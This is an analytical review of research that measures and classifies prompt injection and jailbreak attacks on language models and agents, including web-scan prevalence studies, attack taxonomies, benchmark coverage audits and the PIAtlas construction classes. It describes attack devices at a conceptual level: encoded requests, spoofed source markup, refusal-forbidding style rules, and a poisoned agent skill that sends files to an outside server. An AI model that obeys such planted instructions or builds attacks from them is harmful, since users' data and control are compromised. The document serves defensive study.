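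The data on who planted the text support the same conclusion. About 78 percent of the injections are in the site's own content, 20 percent are in content hosted on someone else's platform, and only 1.4 percent come from user interactions. Just 48 injections promote a job candidate, as when an applicant hides an instruction in a CV. Fewer than one in a thousand are meant to steal data, which was the aim of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

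The researchers also tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 distinct injections, with each page supplied in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text, probably because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and still obeyed it. These results apply to summaries, and an agent with access to email or files could behave differently and do far more damage.

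Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections last a long time, because 93 percent of affected pages with an archived copy already had one three months earlier, and 66 percent had one a year earlier. But this comparison includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out any injection added in the spring and removed in the summer. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find 34 percent of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements, although some sites may have shown different content to the automated browser. A single snapshot therefore probably misses many short-lived injections.

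### Google's 32 percent

Google also searched Common Crawl, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Software first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The Gemini step was necessary because most of the text that looked like prompt injection came from research papers, blog posts and security articles on the subject.

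Google's categories were pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search engine promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft, and destruction. Google labeled only the last two malicious. Most authors seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of three billion pages would contain 50 percent more injections than one of two billion even if injections were equally common in both. The increase may well be real, but it can't be combined with the count by Khodayari and colleagues, because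 most of the injections in that count would not fall into Google's malicious category.

Both searches depend on familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss disguised, unfamiliar and non-English injections, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Google therefore found low sophistication partly because of how it searched. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by researchers at Palo Alto Networks, draws instead on the company's own internet monitoring. It describes disguised injections and ones that change dynamically, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

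Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's findings and a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week, and warned that the web was slowly filling with traps for AI agents. That describes the trend fairly, but many of the known traps are meant to disrupt or deter the AI systems that read them, and few are designed to steal from the people who use those systems.

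### Why malicious attackers are still mostly missing

Researchers publish attacks that worked, and companies usually publish them after fixing the flaw. Failed attacks rarely produce a record, and a successful thief will try not to leave one. Public cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what is possible, but not to how often people try or fail.

Criminals may also have had little use for indirect injection so far. Google argues that these attacks used not to be worth the effort, because they were difficult and the systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. A lack of criminal interest would explain why only thirteen of the 15,387 injections attempted theft, but so would a search method that misses competent thieves. The public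 data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Jailbreaks by malicious users are even harder to observe from outside. They happen in conversations with the provider's model, so the provider often has the only record of them, including the failed attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports are valuable field evidence because they can describe people who would never agree to an interview, but they cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish. Misuse also doesn't always require an attack. A fraudster who asks for a polite business email may get it without breaking any of the model's defenses, so a count of fraud cases wouldn't show how many involved jailbreaks.

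Security companies hold large private logs as well. Lakera runs Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a secret out of a model. Damianakis and Psounis's public collection contains about 222,000 distinct submissions from Gandalf and a related game, Mosscap, but Lakera has kept most of its much larger log private. Releasing the full log would help researchers study skilled or persistent players. They would learn less about malice, since the players are there for fun and some of the published submissions are not attacks.

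### What someone would need to classify an attack

To place an attack under the main axes, a labeler needs its wording, its route and the instructions it was meant to override. Without those instructions, the labeler may be unable to tell an injection from a jailbreak. The labeler also needs to know what the attacker wanted and what happened. Estimating a success rate requires records of failed attempts too. Three of the sources above provide very different parts of this information.

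| Detail | EchoLeak's CVE record | Reddy and Gujral's case study | Khodayari and colleagues' web scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Missing | Illustrative examples | Complete |
| Route | "Over a network" | Email | Web page |
| Instructions to be overridden | Missing | In outline | Unknown, since any AI system might read the page |
| Attacker's aim | Missing | Theft of data, as a demonstration | Inferred from the wording |
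| Outcome | Possible effect only | Worked in the researchers' tests | Unknown outside the experiment |
| Failed attempts | Missing | Missing | Unknown |

Records often omit an attack's wording for a good reason, since anyone could reuse it. In one of the thirteen incidents, the researcher Johann Rehberger withheld the text of an attack that got files out of Claude. Someone who withholds the text could still publish the attack's route, the model's version, the number of failed attempts and the attack's category under a named scheme. Others would have to take the category on trust, but they could count the case.

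## What does sorting the research literature show?

Published papers are easier to classify than incidents, because researchers usually explain how an attack works and report how often it succeeded. Researchers first did this sorting by hand. Lin and colleagues surveyed 129 papers and divided attack strategies into four groups. Three exploit something a model has learned to do (continue a text, follow instructions, or cope with other languages and codes), and the fourth covers direct changes to the model. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 34 jailbreak methods into seven types by their main mechanism.

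Surveys of this size can explain each attack carefully, but they are too small to show how much researchers write about each kind of attack or how their interests change. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues (2026), all at Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to sort the attacks in 932 papers.

### From 932 papers to 507 leaves

The papers date from 2023 to April 2026 and come from Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a public list of security research kept by a company that makes software for testing AI applications. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper, listed every named attack with a description and an example, and recorded whether the paper had introduced the attack or only cited it. The researchers told Gemini to include only attacks on a model in use and to leave out defenses, measurements and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". Gemini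 still listed 414 types of attack on training, such as poisoning training data, which the researchers left out of the taxonomy.

Excluding attacks on training, Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers and none in the other 69. The researchers then merged different names for the same attack. They used software to standardize the spelling and compiled more than 50 sets of variant names by hand, with rules to keep particular attacks from being merged into broad terms such as "gradient-based". This left 2,521 attack groups.

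The last step was to match each group to a leaf of the taxonomy. Fewer than 5 percent of the groups had the same name as a leaf or a similar one. Gemini chose the leaf for the other 95.2 percent by comparing descriptions. The researchers dropped 161 groups that matched no leaf, mostly because they were not attacks or were outside the study's scope. The taxonomy therefore contains 2,360 groups, although the paper's headline figure is still 2,521.

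The taxonomy has 507 leaves. Of these, 430 describe attacks in five categories: jailbreaking, prompt injection, information disclosure, service disruption, and decoding manipulation (interfering with how a model chooses its next token). The other 77 describe methods of finding attacks, such as having one language model write prompts to attack another. The prompt injection category includes only indirect injection, and much of what other schemes call direct injection falls under jailbreaking.

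No paper in the collection mentions the attacks in 106 of the leaves, about a fifth of the total. The researchers added these leaves from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. One is for instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. It makes sense to include such possibilities in a checklist, but they are not findings from the papers.

The other 401 leaves vary widely in size. Sixty hold at least ten attacks each, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. The number of leaves in a category therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided it as well as on how many attacks exist.

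### Four targets and six techniques

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the leaves into a grid, which they used to check what benchmarks test. Its four rows are the attacker's targets, which they derived from STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to think of threats. STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The researchers left out spoofing and repudiation, which they think do not apply to attacks on a model in use, and matched the other four to these targets:

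- **Safety and alignment bypass** (tampering): getting the model to produce harmful text.
- **System and tool hijacking** (elevation of privilege): getting the model to take an action.
- **Information exfiltration** (information disclosure): obtaining information that the system should not reveal.
- **Service disruption** (denial of service): making the system slow, expensive or unreliable.

Of the first two targets, safety bypass covers attacks that succeed once the model writes something harmful, such as the source code of a virus, and hijacking covers attacks that succeed only when the model does something, such as running the code or calling a tool. The difference matters to defenders because a content filter can stop harmful text, while harmful actions call for limits on what the model may access.

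The rule doesn't settle every case. An email assistant that sends a confidential file to an outsider has taken an action and disclosed information, so it could count as either hijacking or exfiltration. The translation app that writes a pirate poem doesn't fit any category well, since the poem is neither harmful text nor an action.

The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defense it gets past.

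| Technique | Defense that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always respects the ranking of its instructions |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that can decode every disguise |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound |
| Indirect injection | A model that reliably tells system, user and outside text apart |
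| Model internals | Protection built into the model's architecture |

Damianakis and Psounis point out that this axis includes delivery. An email that appeals to authority uses persuasion and also arrives by indirect injection. Each leaf can go in only one cell, so the researchers have to choose between the two.

Sorting more papers doesn't make these choices easier. For example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Xu and colleagues group it with other attacks that exploit numerical signals from the model. Iyer and colleagues classify it as obfuscation, on the grounds that its output gets past input filters. Obfuscation is a doubtful fit because GCG adds its string to a request but leaves the request in plain words, with nothing to decode.

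### What researchers write about

GCG is the most frequently mentioned attack in the collection, appearing in 376 papers under 29 names. AutoDAN, another program that generates jailbreaks, appears in 259 papers under 11 names. As a result, readers can't always tell from two titles whether the papers study the same attack, and a careless count would treat one attack as several. Some of the variation may come from Gemini, however, since Iyer and colleagues mention that their software sometimes assigned generic names of its own.

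Attacks like GCG may be rare outside research. GCG computes gradients, which are numbers that show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and an attacker normally needs a copy of the model to compute them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes earlier work in which Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who computed gradients and found none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions. Neither paper is about chatbots, but the field evidence on chatbots is similar. The attackers interviewed in 2022 wrote their prompts by hand, and most of the injections found on web pages were copies of a few templates.

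GCG is probably mentioned in so many papers because researchers who propose a new attack need an established one to compare it with, and each comparison counts as a mention.

Safety bypass, which means getting past a model's safety training, accounts for 377 of the taxonomy's 507 leaves (74.4 percent) and 84 percent of all mentions. Its share of the attack groups in new papers fell from 92 percent in the second half of 2023 to 74 percent in the first months of 2026. Hijacking's share rose from 5 to 16 percent over the same period, as developers gave models more tools.

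The number of attacks grew for all four targets, so researchers haven't lost interest in jailbreaks. The starting point is uncertain because only 42 papers from the second half of 2023 contained attacks, compared with 259 from 2026. The direction of the change is still believable, because few models could use tools in 2023 and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 attacks to the same target as Gemini did.

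The findings on novelty are less convincing. Iyer and colleagues calculated the share of an attack's mentions that came from papers introducing it. The share was 22 percent for jailbreaking, 34 percent for service disruption and 40 percent for information disclosure, and they take the higher figures as a sign that these areas are expanding rapidly. But each later paper that mentions an attack lowers the share, so a high figure could equally mean that other researchers ignored the attack.

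The paper's counts support this second explanation. Dividing the number of novelty claims by the number of attack groups, instead of by the number of mentions, gives between 45 and 55 percent in every category. Service disruption has the lowest rate by this measure, although it has the highest novelty rate according to the paper's conclusion.

### How far to trust the counts

Papers record what researchers consider worth publishing. A program that beats GCG on a standard test makes a good paper, while an old trick that still works usually doesn't. For this reason, even a collection of every paper would be a poor guide to what attackers do.

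Promptfoo's collection leaves out many papers. The company says that a person has to approve each new entry and warns that recent papers may be missing, but it gives no criteria for inclusion, so outsiders don't know exactly how it chose the papers. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo. Nothing suggests that this affected the selection, but published criteria would let outsiders check.

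Iyer and colleagues tested the collection against a survey of AI agent security by Kim and colleagues. The survey cites 26 attack papers of the kind the database is supposed to cover, but the collection contained only eight of them. Iyer and colleagues say the taxonomy still includes every technique in the missing 18, because other papers mention them. This is a good defense of the list of leaves, but not of the percentages. Because the missing papers come from a survey about agents, the collection may have too few papers on hijacking, which would make safety bypass look more dominant than it is.

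The researchers also argue that any bias in the database would strengthen their conclusions. If it has too many papers on popular subjects, they write, neglected subjects must be even more neglected than the study reports. This seems backwards. Suppose one in ten of all papers concerns service disruption, but the database favors jailbreaks, so only one in twenty of its papers does. The database would then make service disruption look half as common as it is.

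Using Gemini to extract attacks from papers introduces a similar bias toward famous attacks. An expert checked 13 papers and found that Gemini had extracted 76 of the 85 attacks they described. The nine it missed were all lesser known, although some papers described them in as much detail as the well-known attacks in the same paragraph.

The sorting is reliable for broad categories but much less reliable for leaves. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same leaf for 70.4 percent of them (a kappa of 0.70) and the same cell of the grid for 86.1 percent. Claude and Gemini agreed less often, on 63 percent of leaves and 80.5 percent of cells.

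The paper also reports that 92 percent of Gemini's choices in a sample of 200 were correct, but that figure depends on how strict the judge is. Of the two experts who marked Gemini's choices, one accepted 92 percent and the other only 72 percent, usually because the second expert wanted a more specific leaf. The experts also disagreed about the cell for 6 of 15 attacks in information disclosure and 4 of 15 in service disruption. These categories are small, so a few changes could noticeably alter their counts.

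### What six benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues used the grid to audit three main benchmarks. HarmBench tests 18 attack methods on 510 kinds of harmful behavior. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, test indirect injection against agents that use tools. The researchers read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attacks to the taxonomy where they could, and noted which cells of the grid those attacks fell in.

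Each number in this table is the count of leaves in a cell. H marks the cells that HarmBench covers, with an asterisk for partial coverage. I marks the cells that InjecAgent covers, and A marks those that AgentDojo covers.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
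| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partly covered cells are excluded. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells. MLCommons (2026) offers a partial explanation for such gaps, criticizing many benchmarks for including some attacks and omitting others without a principled reason.

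The paper overstates two of its results. It reports that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench has no overlap with the others. The paper also suggests that the gap may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing areas of hijacking and exfiltration, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, test one technique in each area.

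Six benchmarks are also a small sample. Damianakis and Psounis list two other public datasets, Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench, which appeared before the audit and contain both direct and indirect attacks on agents with tools. These datasets might well fill some cells in the hijacking row, such as the one for instructional attacks. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that private test suites may cover more cells, but they don't discuss these public ones.

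"Covered" is also a generous term, because five methods are enough for full coverage of a cell, however many leaves it contains. HarmBench fully covers safety bypass by obfuscation with ten methods, all of them programs like GCG that search for effective text. The cell has 125 leaves, and none of the ten methods is simply a cipher or a translation into another language. A company could therefore fully cover a cell without testing most of its leaves.

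### Is an empty cell a gap in testing?

Five cells in the grid have no leaves, meaning that the researchers placed no attack there, and 18 have no benchmark. Four cells have neither.

Iyer and colleagues argue that all five cells without leaves describe possible attacks, in reply to the objection that some combinations may make no sense. They attribute three of these cells to gaps in the collected papers and say that attacks in the other two would have to defeat two defenses at once.

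Most of these blanks seem to come from the grid itself. The clearest case is exfiltration by indirect injection, which the researchers describe as possible but absent from the literature. EchoLeak was an attack of this kind, and the audit lists two benchmarks that test for such attacks. The cell has no leaves because the researchers placed nearly all leaves for indirect injection under hijacking, whereas they sorted the benchmarks' attacks by the attacker's goal. They present the concentration under hijacking as a finding about how indirect injection works, but their own sorting probably produced much of it.

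The cell for disrupting a service with images or sound is blank for a similar reason. The researchers write that the papers contain such attacks, including altered videos that make a model produce more than 200 times as much text, but that these were sorted into neighboring cells. The cell for safety bypass by indirect injection is blank because attackers who plant harmful requests in a document usually also disguise them or add persuasion, and the researchers assign such attacks to other columns. A scheme that allowed several labels could have filled that cell.

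The remaining 14 cells have leaves but no benchmark, and they are better candidates for real gaps. How serious these gaps look depends on whether you count cells or leaves. The covered cells make up 25 percent of the grid but contain about 80 percent of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because a subject with few leaves may be neglected rather than harmless. That is a fair objection to counting leaves, but counting cells gives obfuscation used to disrupt a service, which has one leaf, the same weight as obfuscation used to bypass safety training, which has 125.

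The 25 percent figure also depends on how many categories the grid has. The benchmarks cover three of the four targets if you ignore techniques, and five of the six techniques if you ignore targets. The researchers concede that a coarser grid would give a higher percentage, but they argue that service disruption and model internals would remain uncovered even if the other categories were merged. This is their best argument, and it makes those two gaps far more informative than the percentage.

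The gap for model internals is narrower than it sounds. Some of these attacks require access to the model's weights, which someone testing a commercial chatbot doesn't have. Researchers also measure such attacks with existing benchmarks. The paper cites one attack that succeeded on 96 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 69 percent for GCG. AdvBench is mainly a list of requests, which anyone can combine with a new attack. The benchmarks do lack a standard set of attacks on model internals that everyone runs.

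Service disruption is a gap, at least in these six benchmarks, which judge only what a model writes or does. One published attack makes models use up to 46 times as many tokens to reach an answer, and another cuts a service's capacity to 1 percent. None of the six benchmarks would detect the first attack, because it leaves the answers correct. To show how the grid could help, Iyer and colleagues sketch a benchmark for disruption by instructional attacks, a cell with 37 attack groups from 25 papers. It would record token use, delay, cost, how many requests the system can still handle, and whether the answers are correct.

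## Can categories be derived from how a model handles instructions?

Researchers built most of the categories described so far by collecting attacks and grouping the ones that seemed alike. This method only works for attacks that someone has already tried and recorded. A few researchers have instead started with an account of how a model handles instructions and where an attacker could interfere.

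### Two failures of safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early account of this kind in *Jailbroken*. They traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. For example, the prompt may include harmless-looking style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal, so the model has to break the rules to refuse.

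Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. A model may have learned to read encoded messages from its general training text without being trained to refuse harmful requests written that way. It then understands such a request and answers it as if it were harmless.

Wei and colleagues tested this theory on models from early 2023, using 32 harmful requests and 30 ways of presenting them, including a few controls. On GPT-4, style rules that discouraged a refusal worked for 25 percent of the requests, while the reversed rules worked for none. Encoded requests worked 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 but 3 percent on the weaker GPT-3.5, which usually couldn't understand them. The theory predicts both results. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this confirmation was indirect, because they had no access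 to the companies' training.

The strongest attacks tested combined several methods. Three methods that succeeded 22, 25 and 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 reached 56 percent together, and 94 percent with further additions. Training against one method also left the model open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-playing attack, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests.

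Later researchers mostly used these two failures as a starting point. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and refines them according to the domains of language that a model's training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the two definitions and tests mismatched generalization with combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together.

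The two failures help explain why jailbreaks work, but they are less useful for sorting them into categories. A combined attack can exploit both. An attack's category can also depend on the model. An encoded request that GPT-3.5 couldn't read got past GPT-4, and a later model may have learned to refuse it. The theory also leaves out many prompt injections. For example, an email that asks an assistant to forward a file may contain nothing that safety training taught the model to refuse.

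### From six decisions to six classes

PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, sorts prompt injections into categories that a labeler can check from the text alone. To derive the categories, Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address.

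They call the answer the text's construction. They exclude from the taxonomy the text's delivery, the attacker's goal and the method used to find the text.

Construction and delivery can be hard to tell apart. An attacker might put instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, which is delivery because the model still receives ordinary text. Invisible characters within the text reach the model, so they count as construction.

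Damianakis and Psounis divide a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and they derive one class of attack from each part.

| Decision | Class | What the attacker does | Defense aimed at it | Order of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Obfuscation | Encodes, translates or rewords it | Decoding text before checking it | 1 |
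| Attribute it to a source | Structural spoofing | Imitates the format of a trusted source | Marking outside text as data | 2 |
| Recognize an instruction and rank it | Instruction manipulation | Gives, emphasizes or rephrases a command, or cancels earlier ones | Training models to respect the ranking of instructions | 6 |
| Weigh the reasons for complying | Social engineering | Claims authority, urgency or a good cause | Checking authority outside the prompt | 5 |
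| Judge the request in its situation | Scenario framing | Sets up a role, fiction or special mode | Training that holds up in any role or story | 4 |
| Choose the form of the response | Output coercion | Dictates how the answer begins or forbids a refusal | Checking the model's output | 3 |

The six decisions are a simplified picture of a model's behavior, not of its architecture. Damianakis and Psounis drew on how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and attacks that others had already documented, so the derivation isn't purely theoretical.

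A class applies to a stretch of text, and one attack may contain several stretches. The annotator therefore runs all six tests and assigns every class whose test the text passes. Obfuscation comes first because the other tests require a readable instruction. Instruction manipulation comes last because it is the default for a bare command that passes no other test. The order of the four tests in between should matter less, since passing one doesn't rule out another.

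In one attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, for example, the attacker plants a message in data that an agent will read and wraps it in markup that presents it as a notice to the model. In the message, the attacker claims to be the agent's user, asks the agent to do one extra thing before the user's task, and marks this as important.

1. **Obfuscation:** no, because the message is in plain English.
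2. **Structural spoofing:** yes, because of the markup.
3. **Output coercion:** no, because the message doesn't dictate the form of the answer.
4. **Scenario framing:** no, because the agent keeps its ordinary role.
5. **Social engineering:** yes, because the author claims in prose to be the user.
6. **Instruction manipulation:** yes, because the message adds a step and emphasizes it.

The attack therefore carries three classes. If the attacker removed the markup and left the rest, it would carry two.

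### What the labeled attacks contain

Damianakis and Psounis also merged twenty public datasets into a collection called PICorpus. Removing exact duplicates from the initial 868,374 records left 444,498 distinct instructions. About half come from Lakera's two games and another third from LLMail-Inject, the email competition. They used only datasets whose licenses allowed republishing, so the collection is not a representative sample of attacks.

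They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 of the records, or about 2 percent. These are the 4,663 benchmark templates already mentioned and a random sample of 4,000 templates from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The model labeled one record at a time and quoted the words that justified each label.

To check the model's labels, the first author labeled 300 records without seeing those labels or the source of each record. The two sets of labels had a micro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. They matched exactly on classes for 87 percent of the records, but on techniques for only 56 percent. This is good evidence that the model applies the rules as one of their authors does, but because no one else took part, it doesn't show whether an outsider using the same rules would agree.

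The median benchmark template has two classes and three techniques. Nearly every template carries the default class, instruction manipulation, so a template with two classes usually combines an instruction with one other device. The most common pairs are instruction manipulation with structural spoofing (1,633 templates) and with social engineering (1,360), but these counts mostly reflect how common the second class is. The 482 templates that pair social engineering with scenario framing are better evidence of which devices attackers combine.

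*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise describes a jailbreak as usually combining several techniques. It calls each technique a primitive and an arrangement of primitives a composite. Its testers run and score variants, which are composites with every detail filled in. PIAtlas's labels are closest to a list of primitives. They leave out the arrangement, so two attacks with identical labels may still work quite differently.

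The competition entries were more complicated than the benchmark attacks. 23 percent of the benchmark templates have three or more classes, compared with 77 percent of the competition templates. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks combine only a few classes, which describes the benchmarks much better than the competition.

The classes also differ. The first and last columns of figures below are from Damianakis and Psounis. The middle column is calculated from their counts, without the Agent Security Bench benchmark.

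| Class | All benchmark templates | Without Agent Security Bench | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |

Agent Security Bench makes such a difference because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and those 2,000 are just five wordings, each repeated with 400 tool names. It also supplies about two-thirds of all the templates that have only one class. Without it, the gap between benchmarks and competitors in social engineering shrinks from 37 points to about 15, and output coercion becomes slightly more common in the benchmarks than in the competition. The gaps in obfuscation and structural spoofing remain very large.

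Damianakis and Psounis take the difference as a sign that attackers who face a live defense turn to disguise and false sources. This is plausible, since the entrants knew which defenses they had to beat. But the evidence comes from one competition, where everyone attacked an email assistant. The sample also covers only about half of the first phase and overrepresents entries that triggered the assistant's email tool. Most entries failed, so the percentages measure what people tried, which may differ from what worked.

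The finding is still useful because it shows gaps in the benchmarks that developers often use to test defenses for agents. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn each cover two to four of the six classes, and none contains an attack that uses scenario framing, such as a fictional setting or a special mode. A defense could therefore score perfectly on any of them without being tested against such an attack.

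### Does anything fall outside the six classes?

Damianakis and Psounis tested the coverage of their six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labeling schemes, including the grid that Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues built from research papers. They matched 779 categories to at least one class. The other 709 sort attacks by something else, such as goal or delivery, and none required a seventh class.

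Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are among the 709 because they explain why attacks work, not how attackers build them. The methods Wei and colleagues tested do fit the six classes, mostly as obfuscation and output coercion. Only eight of the 29 older schemes in the main comparison have a category for structural spoofing, the class that appears in three-quarters of the competition templates. MITRE ATLAS has such a category, but NIST and OWASP don't.

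This is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems. Every injection contains some instruction, and an instruction that passes no other test goes into the default class, so no injection can be left over. If someone invented a new way to influence a model, annotators following the tests would probably record it as a plain instruction, and the totals would look normal.

Damianakis and Psounis also decided themselves which of the 1,488 categories belonged to other axes, so an awkward category could end up there instead of counting against the six classes. And because known attacks helped to shape the classes, it isn't surprising that the classes fit them. A better test would have outsiders sort attacks that appeared after October 2026 and record every case where an attack placed in the default class seemed to be of a new kind.

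Damianakis and Psounis don't claim to have proved anything. They call six a heuristic approximation, meaning a workable number that may change, and they treat coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. They also publish criteria for changing the number. A new class must meet all four of these:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It can't become a technique within an existing class without changing the mechanism.
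3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
4. Defenders need a different kind of defense against it.

A candidate that fails either of the first two criteria becomes a technique or sub-technique. The rules don't cover a candidate that meets both but has appeared only twice or has no defense of its own yet. The ordinary tests would put such a candidate in the default class, just when researchers would most want to notice it.

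Two classes should be merged if models process the part of the text each class targets in a single decision, or if every technique in one class also fits the other without a change in mechanism. Testing the first condition requires evidence from inside models, and some already exists. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies how models identify the source of text. Chat systems add markers to show whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the effect of these markers on a model's internal state.

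The probes also responded to style. When text written like a user's message carried the marker for a tool's output, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being the user's, across the four models tested. Plain statements about who was speaking had a similar effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the text the probes scored least likely to be the user's to 70 percent for the text they scored most likely.

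The results from Ye and colleagues, who weren't testing PIAtlas, are relevant to its boundary between imitated markers (structural spoofing) and claims of identity in prose (social engineering). If models process both as signs of the source, the two arguably belong in the same class. This would probably mean moving one technique rather than merging the classes, because social engineering also includes urgency and appeals to sympathy, which don't indicate the source.

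Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports PIAtlas's distinction between a text's source and its reasons. They wrote false reasoning in the style of the model's own. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60 and 63 percent), but when the researchers kept the argument and changed the style, success fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models responded to who seemed to be speaking much more than to the quality of the reasons.

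Damianakis and Psounis also looked for the classes in the attack texts. They used software to group the 4,663 benchmark templates by similarity, without giving it the labels. The groups matched the labels moderately well, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40 against the same labels, so most of the match could come from each benchmark's typical wording. Templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even when they used identical techniques (0.2 percent of pairs, compared with 4.8 percent of random pairs). The software did not find the same construction across differently worded benchmarks, which is the main thing a taxonomy of construction should do.

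### Do agents need new categories?

New kinds of systems are the hardest case for any fixed set of categories. Agents can use software tools, remember earlier conversations and exchange messages with other agents. Attackers can therefore plant instructions in a tool's description or an agent's memory, neither of which existed in the chatbots of 2022.

Microsoft thought that agents needed new categories. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts agents' failures by whether they concern safety or security, and by whether they are new or already existed. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that the company wanted a shared vocabulary for threats that "did not fit existing frameworks".

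*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) makes a more specific argument. A skill is a folder of instructions and programs that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Schmotz and colleagues took a published skill for editing presentations and added a step that looked like a routine backup but sent the file to an outside server. The coding agent Claude Code ran the step without asking the user again because the user had already approved similar commands.

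Many defenses look for instructions hidden in data. Schmotz and colleagues argue that these defenses can't work for skills, because a skill consists entirely of instructions. Similarly, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues that injection into ordinary software exploits a program's failure to keep code and data apart, but that nobody has defined such a separation for skills.

Damianakis and Psounis disagree that this calls for new classes. They see attacks on agents as familiar constructions that arrive through new channels. The false backup, for example, presents an instruction as a routine step, a construction PIAtlas already lists under instruction manipulation. Iyer and colleagues also keep agents within an existing category, placing 19 leaves for attacks through agents and tools under prompt injection.

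The comparison with 44 schemes can't settle this dispute. Damianakis and Psounis left out taxonomies of agent failures on the grounds that these don't classify attack text, and their labeled records include no attacks through skills. Their finding that no scheme required a seventh class is therefore mostly about other kinds of attack.

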